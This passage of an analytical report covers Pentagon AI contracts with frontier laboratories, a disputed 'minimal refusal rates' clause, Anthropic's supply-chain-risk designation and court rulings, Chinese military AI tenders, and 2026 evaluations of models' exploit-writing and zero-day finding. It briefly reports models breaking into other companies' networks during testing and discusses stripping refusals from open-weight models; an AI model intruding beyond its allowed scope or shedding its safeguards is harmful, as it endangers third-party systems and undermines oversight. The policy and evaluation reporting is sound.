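The Pentagon hoped that the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In iterative refinement, users try a model and report where it fails, and the laboratory adjusts it and returns it for another trial. The phrase appears in all four 2025 contracts and is the closest they come to redirecting research, since the laboratories would be changing the models themselves and not just the software around them. But it describes a hoped-for result and does not specify whether the refined model would be a separate military version or the one that civilians also use.

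The areas named for refinement are also vague. "Cybersecurity" could mean repairing flaws, attacking through them, or both. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, objected to the mention of autonomous systems, pointing out that Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after they signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The limits and the contracts do not strictly contradict each other, because an unarmed survey drone is also an autonomous system. But the clause does not distinguish armed systems from unarmed ones, so any limit has to come from elsewhere in the contract or from the company.

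### Risk forecasts and Khlaaf's objection

The laboratories must also take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of models that do not yet exist. The contracts justify this on the grounds that the laboratories have a clear view of what is coming, which could help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise". This reasoning has some merit, because a laboratory's staff know its unreleased models better than anyone else does. But forecasting a model's dangers can also create demand for it. If a laboratory predicts that its next model will find many zero-days, the Pentagon has reason both to strengthen its defences and to want that model before its rivals have one.

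Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's rule change in 2024, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether they were fit to advise on safeguards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to evaluate the risks instead, and considers it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let laboratories settle questions with life-or-death consequences.

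Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon cannot check what the laboratories tell it. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf argued that the department was losing that ability. It had recently cut its office for operational testing by half, and proper testing usually takes much longer than the four contracts allow. The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, provides some independent expertise, but it too depends on laboratories for early access to their models.

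OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defence, and refuse uses that cross its three published red lines, which he said are also in the signed agreement. The statement did not address OpenAI's forecasts or answer Khlaaf's point, since a company could respect all three red lines and still exaggerate the risks that help it sell. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment.

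### The amendments and their redactions

The Pentagon enlarged the contracts as the work went on. New versions list additional deliverables, the things a contractor must supply, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These redactions are more serious than a missing detail in the information-sharing clause would be, because they conceal what the laboratories had to supply, which could be a manual, a budgeting assistant or a tool for finding flaws in foreign networks.

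In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the work to classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without explicit limits, while Google, OpenAI and xAI reached agreements. The Intercept has obtained only OpenAI's contract for this stage, dated February 27, and is waiting for the others.

The contract commits OpenAI to embedding engineers in the military and permits, but does not require, posting them to combatant commands. Cyber Command is a combatant command, so as worded, the clause would let OpenAI's engineers work there. Engineers there might notice misuse and report it. They might also make the model better at the command's tasks, and what they learn could influence OpenAI's later research even if no classified files leave the command.

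The contract also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted in full. The section could give OpenAI the right to inspect how the military uses its model, or it could reserve that power for the Pentagon. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it has for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because The Intercept doesn't have their contracts for classified networks, where one would expect to find the section.

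OpenAI says that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". He announced additions days after the deal, including an assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that outsiders could not tell whether this assurance was binding because OpenAI had not released the contract. The assurance also does not cover Cyber Command, which is not an intelligence agency, although one officer has led it and the NSA at the same time. Paul Nakasone, who once held both posts, now sits on OpenAI's board.

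Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* credits OpenAI with publishing more terms on March 2 but asks how the administration could accept restrictions it had denounced when Anthropic wanted them. One possible answer is that OpenAI's restrictions are looser than they sound. The Intercept reads the deal as allowing any use the government considers legal, while OpenAI insists that the exclusions are real. The unredacted contract would probably show which reading is better, but it might not settle how OpenAI and the department would handle a disagreement in practice.

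### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most contested passage is in the list of deliverables in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" on "national security problem sets". The text defined these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document that records the company's agreement to an expanded P00003.

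The Intercept had asked the government for final contracts only and had told it to leave out drafts. None of the released documents carries a mark to show that it is a draft. The government's explanation then changed several times:

1. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
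3. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
4. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.
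5. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Speaking for OpenAI, Evans said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Evans also said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring" such rates.

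These accounts can be reconciled if OpenAI struck out the phrase before it signed. There would then be two texts numbered P00003, and an official could have filed the wrong one. The lawyer's first confirmation may have rested only on that file. OpenAI may instead have accepted the phrase on February 6 and removed it on February 27, in which case Bliss's statement about active contracts would still be true, but OpenAI's would be false. The signed text of P00003 would show which happened. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it an interest of its own, though the documents and the lawyer's reversal do not depend on its opinion of the company.

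Whoever is right, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording. The February 27 contract also keeps the heading about testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, but everything beneath it is blacked out. So OpenAI appears to have agreed to customise models for national security in some way, even if they refuse as often as the public ones.

It is harder to say how far the clause would have gone. Khlaaf thinks that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant something narrower, since Anthropic openly offers government customers models that refuse less when they handle classified material. The Intercept asked the public version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, and it declined. A military planning such strikes would want a model that helps, and a military hacker would want one that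 writes exploits. But the documents don't describe the requests that the models should stop refusing, so they are not evidence that anyone asked for a model that writes exploits.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. The agreements cover two levels of network, one for classified data and a stricter one for top secret and other highly sensitive information. It was unclear that day whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on those networks.

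Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department now had both proprietary and open-source models. A laboratory that runs a proprietary model on its own cloud can keep its safety filters in place and may be able to see how people use the model. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could hold the parameters itself and train the refusals away without needing a contract clause that allowed it. If the supplier objected, it could withhold little except future versions.

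The announcement limits use to "lawful operational use", so the limit depends on American law and, in effect, on the government's interpretation of it. The phrase does not rule out offensive cyber operations, which American law allows the military to conduct under certain conditions, or autonomous weapons, which no US law prohibits. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

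Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former Pentagon adviser, is less worried. She told DefenseScoop that the agreements were "long overdue" and that putting the standard of lawful use up front was a smart acknowledgement of public anxiety. She expects much of the benefit to come from paperwork, such as forms, briefing notes and talking points. The Pentagon's figures for its unclassified portal are consistent with that. More than 1.3 million people entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, an average of between 15 and 75 each. Most people who use a model that rarely are probably not conducting cyber campaigns with it, but a few dozen specialists could be without noticeably changing the average. The figures also exclude the classified networks, where such specialists would probably work.

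Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals after the break with Anthropic appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts, rather than laws, increasingly set the rules for military AI, and she doubts that they are suited to this. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can amend it without asking anyone else. OpenAI's agreement went through at least two versions in February.

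### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have also tried to obtain the terms. On March 25, 2026, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators sent nine questions to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft AI and Meta, in letters that the U.S. Senate (2026) published. The senators, who describe themselves as among the "most vocal proponents" of military AI in Congress, asked which models the companies had supplied, whether anyone had trained or tested those models for autonomous weapons without human oversight, and what legally enforceable protections existed against bulk surveillance of Americans.

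Two of the senators' questions concern embedded engineers and the blacked-out oversight section. The senators asked whether engineers with security clearances had any way to alert company leaders without clearances to possible misuse. An engineer who sees a model choose a target on a secret network may commit a crime by describing it to a chief executive without clearance. The senators also asked whether any contract limited a company's freedom to tell Congress about unlawful use. The companies had until April 3 to answer.

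Elizabeth Warren, another Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on July 6 that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given no details of the May agreements beyond the words "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). She requested the full contracts with all eight companies and asked whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies wording that it had denied to Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Other questions covered whether the Pentagon used AI tools to help select targets and how it checked their output. She set a deadline of July 20.

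No answers to either set of questions appear to be public. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have since complained to defence officials that the department put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The lawsuit still provides the fullest account of the terms.

Warner's nine questions and Warren's ten focus on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. None is specifically about offensive cyber operations, so even with complete answers the public might learn little about whether the contracts cover work on exploits.

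### Chinese military tenders

China publishes records of some purchases by its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and researchers have used them to study which civilian companies supply the PLA with AI. The largest such study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It identifies 1,560 winning organisations and looks more closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

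Nearly three-quarters of these 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. But 11 of the 15 most frequent winners belonged to the traditional defence sector. An earlier study by CSET, where McFaul and colleagues work, also found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were young private companies.

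Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues still think companies have strong reasons to bid, because a public contract can lead to private ones, registered suppliers can receive subsidies, and military work may bring higher margins than a crowded civilian market. Civilian customers may therefore not always keep a company focused on civilian products. The army may be the better customer for a small robotics firm with many competitors, whose position is very different from that of a laboratory with a large civilian business.

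The study covers only public notices and is missing a set of contracts from early 2023. Its definition of AI-related work is broad enough to include virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The researchers also believe that many of the companies with "no reported state ownership" have informal or hidden ties to the state.

The records for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that makes open-weight models, are closer to the American case. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reprints a Reuters report based on a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. According to Taiwan News' summary of the Reuters report, about a dozen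 tenders from PLA-linked organisations had mentioned DeepSeek's models in 2025. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. It also describes a military unit's notice for a cyber range, a practice network for training staff.

A dozen tenders is a small number, and a tender shows only that someone wanted to buy something. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* notes that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 request for robot dogs that would scout in packs. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that many of the PLA's requests set short deadlines for cheap, quick trials. Some projects may therefore never have got beyond a demonstration.

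The tenders also contain little information about DeepSeek's own research. Because its models are open-weight, an arms maker can build one into a vehicle without signing a contract with the laboratory or even telling it. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore much stronger evidence that the Chinese military wants to use a civilian model than that DeepSeek has changed what it builds.

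## What happened when a laboratory refused terms

Unlike DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, a laboratory that supplies its models under contract can refuse the state's terms. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk twice, under two different laws. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier threatens security, and it limits agencies' and contractors' use of that supplier. A federal court in California has struck down one designation, and a federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

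### From negotiation to designation

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on undisputed facts. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

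From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that might no longer apply as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) adds that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and a more reliable model would not remove that objection.

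On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept and said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it did not. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

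Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks within hours.

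The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page risk memo from Michael dated March 2 and formal designations by Hegseth on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

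### The two companies' terms

OpenAI has published extracts from its February agreement. Anthropic has not published its contract, but its statements and the court evidence describe the two limits and how they worked.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws", including through purchased personal data |
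| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Not one of the two limits | The model may not take decisions that law or policy reserves for a human |
| Breaking into foreign computers | Permitted | No exclusion in the published terms |
| Technical safeguards | The model's training; Anthropic cannot see prompts or switch the model off | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud behind its own filters |
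| People | Anthropic's engineers support the department but have no direct view of how it uses the model | Cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the department |

The companies differ most in how they treat lawful uses they oppose. Anthropic's two limits apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control of a weapon, the clause would not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it.

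OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control has no date.

The companies are closer on surveillance. The additions OpenAI announced on March 2 prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, even with data the government has bought, which closes part of the legal gap that worried Amodei. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

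Neither company has published a term that specifies who settles disagreements. Under OpenAI's agreement, the department would presumably judge first whether a use was lawful. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety filters and could terminate the contract if the government broke it. The extracts don't cover what would happen if a filter blocked a use that the department considered lawful.

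This question became part of the dispute with Anthropic. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. He took this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court described it as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that private companies should not take part in operational decisions. Both descriptions may be fair, but an officer with minutes to act would have good reason to dislike depending on a phone call to a supplier.

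OpenAI has the better case on enforcement. It keeps its models off "edge devices", such as a drone's computer, and says it can run and update classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. Its government models recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI criticised other laboratories for relying on usage policies in this way. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

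Outsiders cannot judge how well OpenAI's safeguards work while the Pentagon keeps the contract's oversight section secret. Even perfect filters would enforce only the rules OpenAI had agreed to. If the rule on weapons depends on department policy, so will any filter that enforces it.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two statutes. As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, the designations rest on separate legal authority, so a court can strike down one without affecting the other.

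The California case concerned the government's use of a 2010 law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, as well as Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The law protects the military's most sensitive information systems and defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

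Lin held that the 2010 law concerns covert acts, so it does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had changed its reasons. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, a second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions of the model. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department tested each new version before use.

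The government had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the records contain no discussion of alternatives. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Michael, for example, argued in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. But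 Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The appeals court ruling

The government made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict.

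Two of the three judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. The 2018 law defines risk more broadly, to include the possibility that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

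Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not go on using old versions forever. This is a better argument than the kill-switch theory, but it applies equally to every laboratory that trains its own models.

The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, so the two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, but they conflict over motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin's case included the angry public posts and the wider ban, which a disagreement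 over two contract clauses does not explain well. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought the word referred to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

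On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling rejects the government-wide ban and the boycott by defence contractors.

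### The argument over "any lawful use"

The government's best argument is about who should decide what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, so a supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of a public decision without answering to the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also filed a brief for the government in the appeals court, makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses after it has taken the business.

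The argument is stronger because only a few laboratories make the best models. OpenAI describes its red lines as "generally shared by several other frontier labs". If all these laboratories enforced the same limits, they could restrict the military much as a law would, without a vote in Congress. However, Congress has not decided every question that "any lawful use" covers. On autonomous weapons, the term in practice leaves the decision to the Pentagon's own policy.

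The government's second argument is about reliability. A manufacturer cannot change an artillery shell after delivering it, but a laboratory decides how each new version of its model behaves, and the buyer may not detect a subtle change in testing. Lawfare, a national security law publication, found serious legal problems with the designation in an early analysis, but conceded that there were some real concerns about the reliability of Claude's vendor.

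A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can choose another supplier without punishing the first. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because the company had openly refused its terms. Open refusal is a strange reason to expect sabotage, since a company that planned to tamper with its model secretly would have done better to sign the contract.

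The reply is less convincing against the narrower exclusion. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so the department could cancel its own contract with Anthropic and still end up using Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use. When the department raised the problem of subcontractors in the California case, Lin had replied that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to provide ways to deal with it. Telling contractors to keep Claude out of military systems is fairly close to choosing another supplier, and is much easier to justify than telling them to end all business with Anthropic, which the government did not try to defend in court.

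### Bargaining power

Anthropic could afford to refuse because of its civilian business, but the government could threaten that business too. A large civilian market helps a laboratory resist military demands only if the state cannot scare away the customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then Lin's injunction was protecting the company.

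Competition weakened Anthropic's position, because OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative on the day of the deadline. OpenAI still told the government that it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. OpenAI's agreement also suggests that the Pentagon will accept written limits if they mostly follow existing law and policy, although the terms might have been weaker or stronger without the pressure on Anthropic.

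Anthropic regained some influence by building a model that the government wanted. It announced the model, Mythos, which has strong hacking skills, on April 7. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, while the government was still defending the designations in court. A laboratory has much less bargaining power if its competitors can match its model.

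The dispute may not be typical. Lin found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. If so, other laboratories have a reason to negotiate privately and avoid criticising the Pentagon in the press. Some may already have won or given up limits this way without outsiders knowing.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned cyberattacks on other countries. By January 2026 the usage policy for its Pentagon work expressly permitted offensive cyber operations, and in his March 5 statement Amodei listed "cyber operations" among the applications Anthropic was proud of. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it could still have used Claude to break into foreign networks. Anthropic never tried to refuse that use, so it is still unknown whether a laboratory could do so successfully.

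## Tests of how well general-purpose models can attack computer systems

Tests published in 2026 suggest that a state rarely has to steer laboratories' research or pay for customised models to get AI that is good at cyber operations. General-purpose models can already find unknown flaws, write exploits and take over simulated company networks. The evidence that they can attack well-defended targets is weaker, and none of these tests measured weapons skills such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage.

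### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes the company's tests. One test used flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The exploits ran against that component in isolation, which is easier than breaking into a complete browser.

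In another test, the models tried to crash roughly a thousand open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). The highest level Opus 4.6 reached was 3, which it did once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Known flaws make an imperfect test because a model may reproduce a solution from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore also had Mythos Preview search for zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. They put each program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

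According to Carlini and colleagues, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had complete, working ones the next morning. The model also found a serious flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but it could not produce a working exploit for it.

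Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept their details secret. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

Other evidence supports the claim about writing exploits better than the claim about finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The count was 142 percent above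 its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May.

Some of that rise may come from more searching, since Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million of free use. Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, also suggest a smaller advance. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on the code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and flagged four others that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which were real and serious.

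### The restricted release

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill with exploits was one of the main reasons. They were most concerned that it could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic first gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. Its founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic (2026). The programme now has three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work.

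The plan was to give defenders time to repair important systems before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, as they had from fuzzers, programs that feed software random data to make it crash. They warned that attackers could have the advantage at first if laboratories released models carelessly.

States can still use a model whose release is restricted, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations. Competitors can also keep developing their own models. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which was close to an early version of Mythos Preview in Epoch AI's comparison, though well behind the version that Glasswing members received.

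### Special training or general progress

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the model's skill at attacking computer systems to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which they said also make it better at repairing flaws. If they are right, ordinary commercial work on programming produces this skill even if no government asks for it.

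The blog essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) accepts that the model improved dramatically but doubts this explanation. Its author suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its developers reward the successes. Finding flaws suits this method because a computer can often check the answer, for example by testing whether the program crashes. The essay offers no evidence for this suspicion, whereas Anthropic knows how it trained the model. But the two explanations overlap, since practice at finding and repairing flaws could count as either ordinary programming work or cyber training.

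Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an attack on one of the British government's simulated networks. Similar progress at another company makes it less likely that Anthropic's progress came from a secret specific to Anthropic. However, both companies could have trained their models on cyber tasks.

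Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, came closer to testing the question in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so removing the material still left 48 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about five-sixths.

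This suggests that most of the new skill came from something other than texts about attacks, most likely general ability. A model that can read long programs, keep track of a plan and recover from mistakes can use those skills in an intrusion. The result also suggests that a laboratory can't easily make a model excellent at programming but poor at hacking just by filtering its training data.

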